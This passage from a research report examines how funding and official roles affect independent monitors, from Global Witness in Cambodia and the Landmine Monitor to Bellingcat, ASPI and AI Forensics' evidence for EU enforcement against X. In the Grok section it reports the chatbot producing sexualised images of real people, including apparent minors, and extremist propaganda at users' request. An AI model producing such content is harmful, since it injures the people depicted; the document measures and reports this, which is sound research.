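The American money could pay for research on casualties, contamination, clearance, aid and similar subjects, but not on ban policy, which covers who uses, makes, stockpiles and transfers mines. The United States has not joined the treaty, so this is the part of the report most likely to contain criticism of the country. The restriction keeps American money out of the most sensitive chapter, but it also leaves that chapter with fewer funders.

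A committee of five NGOs reviews the content with the Monitor's editors and staff. Governments can send corrections, and the report states that its funders do not necessarily endorse it. But some of the NGOs have interests of their own. DanChurchAid and Humanity & Inclusion, for example, run mine-action programmes, and the Monitor reports on whether governments spend enough on such work.

The most serious recent conflict has been over the Mine Ban Treaty itself. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn from it, citing the threat from Russia. None of the five was on the monitor's 2025 list of funders. A break with Norway or Germany, which do fund the monitor, would be a harder test of its independence.

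Funding for mine action in general has become less secure. UN News (2025) pointed to the sector's dependence on a few donors and to the American aid freeze. The Monitor has kept publishing, releasing preliminary casualty data for 40 countries in June 2026 and a sister report on cluster munitions in September. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), by the mine-clearance charity MAG, gives the main figure from the November edition, which is that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, 10% more than the year before.

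States give the report more weight than a campaign document. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2025), hosted the launch of the 2025 edition in Geneva the same week the treaty's members met there. Yet the organisations that produce the Monitor also campaign, as openly as Global Witness did. In Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026), one of the committee's members used the release of the September report to urge states to condemn the use of these weapons.

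Governments probably tolerate this combination because the treaty's members have already accepted the campaign's main aim. An annual survey of public information also seldom threatens anyone's income. Global Witness, by contrast, documented illegal logging by a company whose subcontractor had relatives in the forestry department.

### Whether leaving works as a safeguard

| Monitor | Control of publication | Funders | Ability to leave | Who took over or remained |
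|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Witness in Cambodia | Its own, with a duty to consult from June 2001 | Britain and Australia, then Denmark | Free to leave, but the government ended the role first | SGS |
| SGS in Cambodia | Its own, after a government review | A World Bank loan, through the agency it checked | Free to leave, with other business at stake | Nobody for at least a year |
| NGOs in the Kimberley Process | Each NGO's own | Each NGO's own donors | Free to leave, and two did | The rest of the coalition |
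| Landmine Monitor | A committee of NGOs | Nine governments, the Holy See and private donors | Its NGO owners could stop publishing | States' reports on themselves |

Global Witness had a strong right to publish but little protection against being replaced. The World Bank's condition required a monitor but evidently did not specify what the monitor could see or publish. According to Global Witness's article, the bank used the appointment of SGS to justify releasing the last $15 million of the loan. A government that invites imitation election monitors exploits the same weakness. A law that required AI companies to admit an outside evaluator would also have this weakness if it did not specify what the evaluator could see and publish.

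Leaving the Kimberley Process probably protected the two NGOs' reputations, since governments could no longer cite their presence as a sign of approval, though nobody seems to have measured this. The departures did not fix the scheme, whose members were still discussing the definition of conflict diamonds six years after Global Witness left. Scrutiny continued because the coalition stayed, but its presence also made the departures less damaging to governments, which could still say that civil society was taking part.

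Global Witness lost access to official files when it was dismissed, but it still had an audience. In 2004 King Norodom Sihanouk publicly thanked it for showing how fast Cambodia was losing its forests. Official scrutiny clearly shrank after the dismissal, but the effect on the forests is much harder to judge. Forest crime seems to have fallen while Global Witness was the monitor, but the government also suspended logging in January 2002, which may explain some of that fall.

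Three famous cases cannot show how often an official role compromises an NGO. They became famous because the monitors quarrelled in public or kept publishing for decades. An NGO that quietly softened its reports, as co-optation theory predicts, would not attract that attention. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one safeguard. The Landmine Monitor, for example, has several funders, controls its own text and uses a relatively uncontroversial method, and any of these could explain why it has lasted.

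For Cambodia, ODI suggested that a body that does not campaign serve as the official monitor, while NGOs outside the arrangement kept up the pressure and also checked the monitor. An SGS employee told ODI that Global Witness had helped to reduce illegal logging as an outside watchdog. But outside NGOs can only play this role if the government lets them work. Global Witness kept investigating Cambodia's forests after its dismissal until, as Cambodia Daily's *Ostracized NGO Refuses To Be Felled by Gov't* reported, the government turned one of its staff away at the border and banned several others.

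## Journalists and open-source investigators whose findings go to courts and governments

Most reporters and open-source investigators, who work from public material such as satellite images and social media posts, have no official role like the one Global Witness held in Cambodia. They publish their findings, which prosecutors or ministries may then use. Their independence comes under more strain when a court wants the reporter to testify or when a government starts paying for the work.

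### When a court wants the reporter

In February 1993 the Washington Post published an article by its correspondent Jonathan Randal about the Bosnian city of Banja Luka. It quoted Radoslav Brdjanin, a Bosnian Serb housing official, as wanting "an ethnically clean space through voluntary movement". Nine years later Brdjanin was on trial at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) for crimes that included deportation. Prosecutors wanted to use the article as evidence of his intent. His lawyers disputed the quotations and said they would want to question Randal if the judges admitted the article. Randal refused to testify, and in January 2002 the trial judges subpoenaed him.

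The trial judges saw little harm in this. Randal had already published the interview and named his source, and they thought anyone who makes a claim in public must expect to defend it. He had also retired from war reporting and lived in France, so they did not think he was in danger.

Randal appealed, with support from 34 media companies and journalists' associations. They argued that making him testify would harm other reporters' work. Someone who gives an interview expects to see it in a newspaper, but does not expect the reporter to help convict them. If reporters can be forced to testify, people who commit war crimes will stop talking to them, keep them away from the places where crimes happen, and perhaps attack them. Courts would suffer too, because reporters' work has given the tribunal's investigators important leads. IWPR's *US Journalist Fights Subpoena* notes that the appeal quoted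 a similar warning from Richard Goldstone, the tribunal's first chief prosecutor.

The prosecution replied that the danger comes from publication. A commander already has a reason to hate a reporter who exposed them in a newspaper, it argued, and later testimony about the same facts adds little to the risk.

In ICTY's *Decision on Interlocutory Appeal* (2002), the appeal judges mostly sided with Randal. They admitted that nobody could know how much forced testimony would hamper reporters, but found the risk too serious to dismiss. They reasoned that people in a war zone are unlikely to know the legal difference between a confidential source and a named one, so the risk depends on whether they believe a reporter could end up testifying against them. The judges had to choose between several tests for when a court may compel a war correspondent to testify.

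| Proposed by | When a court may compel a war correspondent to testify |
|---|---|
| Trial judges | The testimony is pertinent to the case |
| Appeal judges (adopted) | The testimony has direct and important value for a core issue, and the court cannot reasonably get the evidence elsewhere |
| Media organisations | The testimony is essential to deciding guilt or innocence, and the court cannot get the information by any other means |
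| Randal | As above, and the testimony breaks no confidence, endangers neither the reporter nor the reporter's family or sources, and sets no precedent that would needlessly put other reporters at risk |

The party that wants the testimony must prove both parts of the test the appeal judges adopted. The appeal judges thought that the trial judges' version protected reporters no better than any other witness, and that Randal's would have given reporters almost complete immunity.

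Some of the tribunal's judges had reservations. Randal spoke no Serbo-Croatian and had relied on another journalist to interpret. Judge Shahabuddeen agreed that the subpoena should be set aside, but only because the court could have questioned that journalist instead. In 2003, Judge Taya thought the test gave too little protection to anything a reporter had left out of the article. She argued that interviewees can foresee that a reporter will stand by the published text, but not that a court will force the reporter to disclose the rest.

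The prosecution also worried about losing essential evidence and about fairness to defendants, who may be unable to cross-examine the journalist whose article is used against them. The appeal judges answered that a court can admit the article without its author's testimony and give it less weight. In ICTY's *Decision on Prosecution’s Second Request for a Subpoena of Jonathan Randal* (2003), the trial judges reconsidered whether to call Randal and refused, but admitted the article. They noted that its weight would depend largely on how well the interpreter had spoken the language.

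In 2001 Randal told prosecutors that the quotations were accurate, but he later argued that he could not vouch for them and that his testimony would be of little use. The trial judges pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the reason for protecting war correspondents, which is that they supply accurate information. He avoided testifying partly by playing down what he could confirm about his own article.

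Understandably, the evidence for the feared harm consists mainly of statements by people in the news business, and it is not very strong. Several war correspondents, including two from the BBC, had already testified voluntarily. The ruling is also narrow. It covers people who report, or investigate in order to report, from a conflict zone. It seems to exclude an analyst who identifies an army unit from a desk in another country and a journalist who investigates a welfare algorithm. Many national laws protect reporters only when confidential sources are involved.

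### Evidence that can outlast its author

Open-source investigators can avoid part of Randal's problem, because a court can look at a video or a satellite image for itself. But the court still has to know where the material came from and whether anyone has altered it. The *Berkeley Protocol*, a manual from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, explains how to collect such material so that lawyers can use it.

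Before a court will admit open-source material, lawyers usually have to establish its authenticity and its chain of custody. Authentic material is what the lawyers present it as, and the chain of custody is a record of who has held it since someone collected it. Investigators therefore have to think about a trial when they first save a file, perhaps years before one begins. AFCEA's *The Berkeley Protocol* adds that they should identify the type of investigation and what it is for, such as a criminal case.

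Suppose an investigator finds a video of soldiers loading children onto a bus. The person who posted it may delete it, so the investigator saves the original file with its web address and the time of capture, then computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A log records everyone who later receives a copy. If a defence lawyer claims that someone edited the video after collection, the court can compute the hash again and compare the two results. The hash cannot show that the video was genuine when it was posted, so the investigator must also match the buildings, weather or shadows to a place and date.

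None of this obliges a judge to accept the material. White writes in *Closing cases with open-source* that international criminal tribunals have had few opportunities to rule on videos and posts that ordinary users put online. Careful handling makes it much more likely that prosecutors can use the material, but little case law shows how much weight judges will give it.

The standard also creates a problem for newsrooms. A reporter who preserves everything for a future prosecution is more useful to a court but starts to look like the prosecutor's assistant, which is what Randal's supporters feared. The manual does distinguish official investigators from non-governmental ones, and the United Nations' *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* lists measures to protect people's digital, physical and psychological safety.

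Much of the public evidence about AI would fall short of this standard. The screenshots of chatbot conversations that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected from X can alert an authority to a problem, but they are easy to fake. A shared link to the conversation is better evidence as long as the company keeps the page online. An investigator who expects a legal case would have to save that page promptly and record the chatbot's version, if the company discloses it.

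### Bellingcat and the National Endowment for Democracy

Bellingcat, an investigative group that works from open sources, has accepted money from the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a non-profit funded by the US Congress. Kennard and Curtis (2022), in *‘CIA Sidekick’ NED Gives £2.6M to UK Media Groups*, calculated that the NED had given more than £2.6 million over five years to seven British media groups, including Bellingcat, Article 19 and the Thomson Reuters Foundation. Declassified UK, which first published the article, quoted a former CIA officer who called the NED a vehicle for American propaganda.

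The grants justify questions, because they gave a group that investigates governments an indirect financial tie to one of them. But the grant total and the officer's opinion are evidence about the funder. To show that the money distorted Bellingcat's findings, a critic would need more specific evidence, such as a published conclusion that fails when others check it, or an investigation that editors dropped because it would have embarrassed the US government.

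Bellingcat's rules address part of the criticism. Its *Fundraising Policy* (2022) barred direct contributions from national governments, with an exception, and contributions from foundations that might use their money to influence an investigation. Bellingcat also promised in the policy that no funding would stop it from criticising a funder. Because the ban covered only direct government contributions, it could still allow grants from the NED, which is legally a non-profit but is funded by Congress.

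Bellingcat's *Fundraising and gift acceptance policy* (2025) describes the group as independent of any government and sends unclear cases to an ethics committee. The group now also promises never to accept funding that could compromise its independence. It still decides which funding that is, so a reader who distrusts Bellingcat has little reason to be reassured.

Bellingcat's promise to publish its methods with every finding is worth more, because readers can check whether it is kept. Bellingcat also says it never uses anonymous sources. Readers therefore have to take less on trust, but the policy probably rules out some stories that only an insider afraid to be named could tell.

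The clearest harm from the NED money was therefore to Bellingcat's reputation. A government that Bellingcat accuses can talk about the grant instead of the evidence, and some of its audience will listen.

### The Yale lab and its archive

Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab lost its funding from the US State Department, which had begun to support the lab's work on Ukraine in 2022 as part of a programme called the Conflict Observatory. The lab used satellite images and other open sources to trace children whom Russia had taken from occupied areas. It found that Russian authorities were changing children's names and birth dates, which makes them harder to find. The federal funding came to $6 million, according to Yale Daily News' *Yale Humanitarian Research Lab resumes work after federal funding halt* (2025).

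The department halted the funding in late February 2025. Its spokeswoman, Tammy Bruce, said officials had assessed a range of grants by whether they served America's interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *State Department cuts funding for program tracking abducted Ukrainian children*. Her explanation reflects the new administration's priorities and gives no reason to doubt the lab's accuracy.

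When the lab lost its funding, its researchers also lost access to their own database, according to Kyiv Independent's *Trump administration cuts funding for initiative tracking Russian abductions of Ukrainian children*. Seventeen members of Congress wrote that they had reason to believe someone had permanently deleted the data, which the lab had been preserving for Ukraine and the EU police agency Europol. State Department officials denied this, and one told KION that the data was on a platform owned by MITRE, a non-profit that took part in the programme. Human Rights Watch's *Trump Administration Shutters Research Lab Tracking Stolen Ukrainian Children* (2025) warned that the cut might have compromised evidence of war crimes.

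Losing access to files when a funder leaves is a serious problem for anyone who follows the Berkeley Protocol. Even if the chain of custody was perfect until then, investigators cannot vouch for what happened to the files afterwards.

The department soon restored the contract for six weeks, but only so that the lab could transfer its data, according to WORLD's *U.S. defunds search for Ukraine’s children of war*. By June the lab had transferred the data and was preparing to shut down its Ukraine work (Fratsyvir, 2025, *With only 2 weeks of funding left, US group tracking Russian abduction*). Thirty members of Congress, two of them Republicans, asked the department to keep funding the lab. Private donations then kept the search going while the lab looked for other funders, according to Yale Daily News' *Efforts to find missing Ukrainian children sustained by individual donors*.

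While the funding lasted, the lab's findings suited its funder, since the Biden administration was supporting Ukraine against Russia. This tells us little about whether the findings were right, but it means nobody saw how the lab would have handled a finding its funder disliked. The case is much better evidence that the lab's work was fragile, because one change of government nearly ended it. A separate copy of the archive under the lab's own control would have reduced the damage.

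### A think tank that its government owns

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) depends on the state more than Bellingcat or the Yale lab do. The Australian government set it up in 2001 as an alternative source of defence advice and still owns it. The defence minister appoints its governing council, which includes a nominee of the opposition leader. ASPI's *2024–25 Annual Report* (2025) gives an unusually full account of its income, which is grouped here into broader categories.

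| Source of ASPI's income, 2024–25 | Amount (A$ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defence, two operating grants | 6.50 | 45% |
| Projects and sponsorship from federal agencies, a third of it from Defence | 2.98 | 21% |
| Foreign governments | 1.44 | 10% |
| State, territory and local governments | 0.53 | 4% |
| Companies, including arms makers | 1.51 | 11% |
| Civil society and universities | 0.67 | 5% |
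| Events, interest and other | 0.69 | 5% |

Governments supplied about 80% of ASPI's money, the Department of Defence alone supplied just over half, and donations came to A$1,050. ASPI nevertheless credits its independence to a diversified funding model.

The government has used ASPI's work. Peter Varghese, a former senior official whom it asked to review its funding of security research, recalled that an ASPI report in June 2003 was widely seen as the intellectual precursor of the Australian-led mission to Solomon Islands. In his *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work* (2024), he also praised ASPI's research on the Uyghurs in China as a textbook example of using open sources.

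Varghese's main criticism was that too many opinion pieces by ASPI's previous executive director rested on personal opinion instead of ASPI research, and that some were partisan. He blamed the council for letting this damage the institute's reputation. He also reported complaints that some of the research was too ideological. He did not set out to grade recipients in detail, so neither his praise nor those complaints show whether particular findings were right.

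Varghese said it would be dangerous for the government to cut ASPI's funding because it disliked the institute's views. He proposed that the council choose the executive director instead of the minister, and that the opposition leader and the council itself appoint some of the council's members. But he also recommended a government observer on the board, competitive tenders for operating funding every five years, and an end to public funding for ASPI's Washington office. The office was supposed to influence American policy, which he thought was the Australian embassy's job.

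The government accepted most of Varghese's 14 recommendations. Senator Paterson claimed in an opposition press release, *Varghese review recklessly undermines our national interest* (2024), that the changes would leave ASPI "neutered". ASPI's current director, Justin Bassi, saw a pattern of growing government control. His predecessor, Peter Jennings, told PS News (2025) that he had watched officials try to muzzle the institute many times over 20 years. An open tender makes it harder for ministers to quietly reward a favourite, but it also gives them a regular opportunity to drop a critic and say the decision was about quality.

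The first such round is now under way. The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Strategic Policy Research Program grants now open* (2026) announces A$59 million over five years for new and existing institutions, and applications closed at the end of September. ASPI also needs a new director, because Bassi will not seek a second term. The defence minister will probably make the final choice despite Varghese's advice, according to Greene's *Security think tank ASPI in search of new head after director leaves*. The grant winners and the choice of director will be better evidence of political control than anything in the review.

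ASPI has clashed with the government over China, and in 2026 a minister used ASPI's own conference to attack the accuracy of a report on cuts to military funding. These disputes are evidence of some independence from ministers. They are weaker evidence of independence from the Department of Defence or the arms companies among ASPI's sponsors, which could all gain from higher military spending.

Company funding raises similar questions about ASPI's technology research. Cisco, which sells network equipment, paid A$100,000 for a project on high-risk technology vendors in the Asia-Pacific, a subject in which any vendor has a commercial interest. Google and Amazon's cloud business were also sponsors, in a year when ASPI received a foundation grant to study AI and human rights. Nothing in the accounts suggests that a sponsor changed a finding. ASPI publishes the payments, so readers of its technology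 reports can at least consider them.

The funding has made ASPI easier to dismiss and to disrupt. Beijing calls it "anti-China", and in 2020 demanded that Australia stop funding it. In 2025 the US State Department paused its grants, and ASPI had to suspend some of its China research, as Capital Brief's *ASPI suspends China research as Trump’s cuts bite* reported. American money was only about 6% of ASPI's income that year, but a small grant can be a project's only funding.

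### How far open methods replace independence

Readers who can check a result themselves do not have to trust the funder, or even the investigator. Someone who thinks all American grants come with instructions can still buy a satellite image of the same camp taken on the same day and count the buildings. Readers could not check Randal's article this way, because its accuracy depended on an interpreter's skill. With a recording of the interview, any competent translator could have checked the quotations, and the court would have had less need for either journalist.

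This works only for evidence that investigators can share. The Conflict Observatory's files included biometric data, which nobody should publish, especially about missing children. In such cases a second team could check the work confidentially, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, but someone has to pay that team and decide whom to admit.

Open methods also do nothing to keep the money coming, and they cannot correct for a funder's choice of subjects.

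These methods suit some questions in AI oversight much better than others. Lighthouse could publish its analysis of the Swedish welfare model because a state inspectorate had released the data. Satellite images can show that a company is building a data centre and roughly how large it is, whoever pays for them, but not which chips are inside or what the company is training on them. To establish that someone smuggled those chips past export controls, an investigator would probably need shipping records or an account from someone in the trade. That person could face prosecution and would have good reason to ask whether the reporter might have to testify.

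## Non-profit evidence in European enforcement against AI services

AI Forensics, a Paris-based non-profit, is one of the open-source investigators that now supply evidence to regulators, in its case European authorities. Regulators can fine a company but must first show it much of the evidence against it. AI Forensics gathers public material from platforms and chatbots, often without the companies' cooperation, and takes its findings to journalists and regulators. It published a study of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his platform X, three weeks before the European Commission, the EU's executive, opened an investigation into the problem the study had examined.

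### Counting Grok's images

In late December 2025, X users were replying to other people's photos and asking Grok to undress them or put them in a bikini. Grok posted the results publicly. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, describes how AI Forensics measured this:

1. On 2 January, Bouchaud collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and 20,000 images that Grok had generated, all from the previous eight days. Bouchaud did not filter either sample by content.
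2. A language model from the French company Mistral sorted the posts by what the user wanted. At least a quarter asked for an image.
3. A Google model labelled each image for the apparent age and gender of anyone in it, for minimal clothing such as underwear or a bikini, and for public figures.
4. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, which confirmed the proportions for clothing and gender, and then went through the images of people who looked 18 or younger.

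People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people looked like women. About 2% of the images, or roughly 400, seemed to show someone aged 18 or under. Bouchaud found that 30 of these showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. Grok had also produced Nazi and Islamic State propaganda.

Bouchaud does not generalise beyond the sample and offers no legal assessment. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a later AI Forensics brief, describes all 50,000 posts as requests for images, although the original study found only that at least a quarter were. The error does not affect the percentages for images, but a company's lawyers would look for mistakes like this.

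The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, made a separate estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated between 29 December and 9 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. An OpenAI model classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. CCDH also estimated that 23,000 sexualised images showed children. That figure rests on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000.

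| | AI Forensics | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| Dates of the images | 25 December–1 January | 29 December–9 January | 1–7 January |
| Labelled by | A Google model | An OpenAI model | Two AI models |
| Main result | 53% showed minimal clothing | 65% were sexualised | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days |

The New York Times (2026) used one model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting total. The three studies used different dates and definitions, so their figures are unlikely to match exactly, but all three found that Grok was producing sexualised images on a very large scale.

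The two groups' figures agree less about children. AI Forensics' 30 images were 0.15% of its sample, while CCDH's share was about 0.5%. Either group could have misjudged ages, since an image seldom proves how old someone is. According to Red Hot Cyber, CCDH staff checked the images of children by hand, which would remove false alarms but would not find children the model had missed.

Others reported the estimates with more certainty than CCDH had. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether the people in the images had consented. Yet an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), calls all 3 million images non-consensual. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) presents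 the estimate for children as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. An authority that relied on either version would claim more than CCDH had found.

### Evidence that came first and evidence the Commission used

It is hard to tell from the order of events what AI Forensics achieved. After two members of parliament raised the matter, French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, three days before AI Forensics published its report. The Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and opened its formal investigation on 26 January. By then it could have drawn on AI Forensics, CCDH, the press or its own tests.

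*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), the notice that opened the case, does not name any outside evidence. The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent it a special risk report beforehand, as the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires. AI Forensics gave material from a further 2,000 Grok conversations to French regulators and to Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger, but this does not prove that anyone acted on it.

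The Commission's investigation was still open in early December 2026. Vergnolle argues that X should have covered Grok in its yearly reports on the risks its service creates, but none of the three reports mentioned it. In one of them, X rated the spread of child abuse material as low risk.

The Commission's earlier case against X is better documented. It ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine, the first under the DSA. It concerned paid "verified" badges, a public database of advertisements and researchers' access to data. None of these is an AI service, but the published reasoning shows how the Commission uses non-profit evidence.

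Bouchaud, then writing for a Paris research institute, tested X's advertising database with a random sample of 250 advertisements that 151 French users had seen on the platform. Only 58% were in the database. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (European Commission, 2025) cites this study and describes the Commission's own check. In May 2024, the Commission downloaded one advertiser's records and found more than 260 advertisements. When it repeated the search in June for the same period, the file was empty, although some of the advertisements were recent enough that X still had to list them.

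The Commission also interviewed non-profit researchers. One had emailed X on behalf of AI Forensics about an error that blocked automated searches of the database, and had received no reply. AI Forensics therefore contributed to the X case, but its influence on the Grok case remains unproven.

X disputed some of this evidence. It argued that a report by the Mozilla Foundation and the non-profit CheckFirst was meant to promote industry good practice, not to test legal compliance. It also objected to the interviews, because people who mislead the Commission in reply to a formal written request face penalties, while an interviewer can steer the conversation and write the notes afterwards. According to X, emails showed that some interviewees had resisted the Commission's attempts to present their comments as evidence of a breach. The Commission said that the claim that it had influenced the minutes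 was unsubstantiated, and that it had relied primarily on its own evidence.

That last answer is fairly convincing for the advertising database, because officials repeated the tests themselves. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, observes that outsiders could in principle reproduce most of the results without confidential information. A reader who distrusts Bouchaud's funders can still rely on the empty file that the Commission obtained itself.

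X also pointed out that its external auditors had found that the database met the legal requirements. X paid these auditors, and an outside researcher could not find 42% of the sampled advertisements in the database they approved. The auditors may have interpreted the law more loosely, so the contrast does not prove bias, but it is consistent with the results from Gujarat.

### Who released the X decision

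The Commission's use of AI Forensics' evidence later exposed the group. Its director and co-founder, Marc Faddoul, told Ströbele Romero in *We can have retaliation against us* that the US Department of Justice had obtained "the whole investigative file" from X and leaked it with the group's names unredacted.

Other accounts differ on who released the material and how much. *EU Decision Behind €120m Fine on Musk's X Released by US Lawmakers* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee published the decision after issuing a subpoena. *Reasons for EU's €120m fine on X published by US House Judiciary* (MLex, 2026) dates the release to Wednesday 28 January and describes a 183-page document. The Commission's file was far larger, at about 3,800 documents.

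X itself probably never held the full file. It received the documents that the Commission had cited in its preliminary findings and, after its advisers asked for more, a few dozen others. Its outside advisers could see the whole file, but only over five days in a room at the Commission, on laptops without an internet connection. Faddoul seems to have confused the Judiciary Committee with the Justice Department, and the decision with the file behind it. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) calls the released version "inconsistently redacted". Many details about researchers who applied to X for data were blacked out, but AI Forensics' name was still legible.

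Faddoul's main complaint is still valid despite these errors. AI Forensics had no say in whether its name appeared, and the release came weeks after the US government had announced visa bans on several European non-profit leaders. The Commission said it checks decisions for third parties' confidential information before publishing them, and the committee released this one before the Commission did. MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reports that the Commission's version came out in May.

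The Commission cannot promise its sources complete secrecy, because a company has a right to see the evidence against it. It can remove a researcher's name from interview notes before giving them to the company, as it did in this case. But once a company holds a document, a foreign legislature may be able to demand it. US House Judiciary Committee staff say in *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026) that the committee has subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments.

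### Working for regulators without knowing the case

Faddoul says AI Forensics usually chooses its own investigations and takes the results to a regulator. Sometimes a regulator makes a specific request, with or without payment. The group does some of this work unpaid because it serves its mission of holding platforms to account, but Faddoul says it cannot do so systematically.

AI Forensics gets its core funding from three private donors: the Open Society Foundations, Luminate and the Limelight Foundation. Core grants are not tied to a particular project, which probably helped the group to study Grok within days. This funding leaves the group dependent on donors, but it can start work without a ministry's approval.

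Much of the available EU money comes through Horizon, the EU's research programme. Faddoul says the grants typically last three years and require a consortium of ten or more organisations. Researchers can't predict three years ahead which problem will matter most. He gives the example of online age checks, which have become a political priority only in the past two years. He wants shorter, more flexible grants, and sees the current negotiations over the EU's long-term budget as a chance to get them.

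Faddoul does not mention that shorter grants would put the group under pressure to win renewal every few months. Officials could then direct it towards whatever their superiors currently care about. Faddoul does say that politics influences enforcement. Age checks and action against child abuse images have support across parties and on both sides of the Atlantic, while disinformation about climate change has become a lower priority. A three-year grant is clumsy, but it gives researchers some protection from changes in political priorities. Flexible core funding would solve more of the problem than a series of small contracts, such as those the EU's AI Office uses to buy evaluations.

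Regulators also tell AI Forensics very little. Faddoul says they let the group know that they have received its evidence, but not what the case contains or when a decision will come. He called the group "a pivotal actor" in the case against X. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that it relied primarily on its own evidence, and outsiders can't judge how much the group contributed while most of the file remains closed.

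Faddoul nevertheless prefers not to know the details of a case because he thinks this protects the group. He does not explain why, but one likely reason is that people who don't know confidential details cannot leak them and are less useful targets for a subpoena.

Not knowing the regulator's case may also protect a non-profit's findings. If officials told AI Forensics that they needed to show that at least half of Grok's images were sexualised, its staff might unintentionally count borderline images until they reached that figure. For the same reason, forensic laboratories sometimes don't tell analysts which sample belongs to the suspect. Keeping the non-profit uninformed also weakens a company's claim that the regulator coached its witnesses, as X alleged about the interviews.

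A group that knows nothing about a case cannot correct an official who misreads its work. If the Commission had described AI Forensics' 50,000 posts as 50,000 requests for images, AI Forensics would not have seen the mistake before publication. An authority could reduce this risk by showing each group only the passages about its own work. It could also warn the group when a decision that names it is about to be published, without disclosing the rest of the case.

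Faddoul says the Commission gives AI Forensics no help if a company or a foreign government retaliates, and he asks for a legal safe harbour for public-interest research.

### Independent of companies, but not of governments

Anyone can send the Commission a report, so AI Forensics did not have to prove its independence before submitting evidence. The DSA sets conditions only for outsiders who want a special status or access to data.

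| Role | Must be independent of | Must disclose | Rule on ties to governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted flagger (Article 22) | Online platforms | Its reports of illegal content, and how it stays independent | None |
| Vetted researcher with access to internal data (Article 40) | Commercial interests | Who funds the research | None |
| Researcher using public data (Article 40) | Commercial interests | Who funds the research | None |
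| Group that sends in its own findings | Nobody | Nothing | None |

Under Article 22, trusted flaggers must have expertise and work diligently, accurately and objectively. They need not be independent of the state, and the Act's preamble names police units as possible flaggers. Under Article 40, vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, which can be a public university. A researcher paid entirely by a ministry could satisfy either article, though Article 40 would require the researcher to disclose the payment.

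Article 50 of the Digital Services Act comes closest to protecting against government influence. It forbids the national regulators that appoint trusted flaggers and vet researchers from taking instructions from any other public authority. This should stop a minister from ordering a regulator to appoint a friendly group, but it does not stop a ministry from funding that group. The article also does not cover the Commission, which oversees the largest platforms and is led by politicians.

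X turned researchers' duty to disclose their funding into a much wider demand. Its application form asked about their organisation's board members, affiliations and indirect sources of money, which the Commission found went beyond the law. Two researchers feared that X, which was suing some of its critics at the time, was using the form to map who funds the whole field. A company can thus use a rule meant to reveal conflicts of interest to learn which donors to pressure.

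Researchers also changed their plans to get access. X approved only 12 researchers between August 2023 and May 2024. One successful applicant told the Commission that they had written a "conservative" proposal that X could not refuse. X then asked three times for confirmation that the project would cover only misinformation about elections. This is rare direct evidence that control over access can narrow what a watchdog studies, even when the watchdog has a legal right to the data.

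AI Forensics avoids that pressure by scraping public pages. X's terms forbid this, and the Commission objected to the ban because some research is impossible without scraping. But scraping cannot reveal what a company knows internally or what users ask a chatbot in private.

That limit matters more now that the DSA is starting to apply to chatbots themselves. In January 2026 the Act applied to Grok on X but not to Grok's separate website and app. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA, which brings yearly risk assessments and audits and the Article 40 rules on data for researchers. For X, these duties started four months after the Commission's notice, so for ChatGPT they should begin around December. OpenAI will then have to decide which researchers qualify for public data, as X did.

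### Do state-funded flaggers act for the state?

American Republicans have accused the Commission of using non-profits to censor speech. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a House report alleges that the Commission relied on "left-wing NGOs" to coerce platforms into removing lawful posts. The charge is most concrete for trusted flaggers, because some receive public money. Germany's first, REspect!, was partly funded by the federal and Bavarian governments when the regulator appointed it in October 2024.

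Critics can make a serious case without alleging any secret instructions. Governments write the laws on illegal speech, a public authority appoints the flagger, and a ministry may pay the flagger's staff. The platform could be fined up to 6% of its global revenue for breaching the Act, a threat that the House Judiciary Committee (2025) emphasises. If a report is doubtful, the platform risks less by deleting the post than by defending it. The government can therefore get lawful criticism removed that it could not have banned openly. A flagger that depends on the ministry also has a reason to report the government's opponents more eagerly than its supporters, even if each report is defensible.

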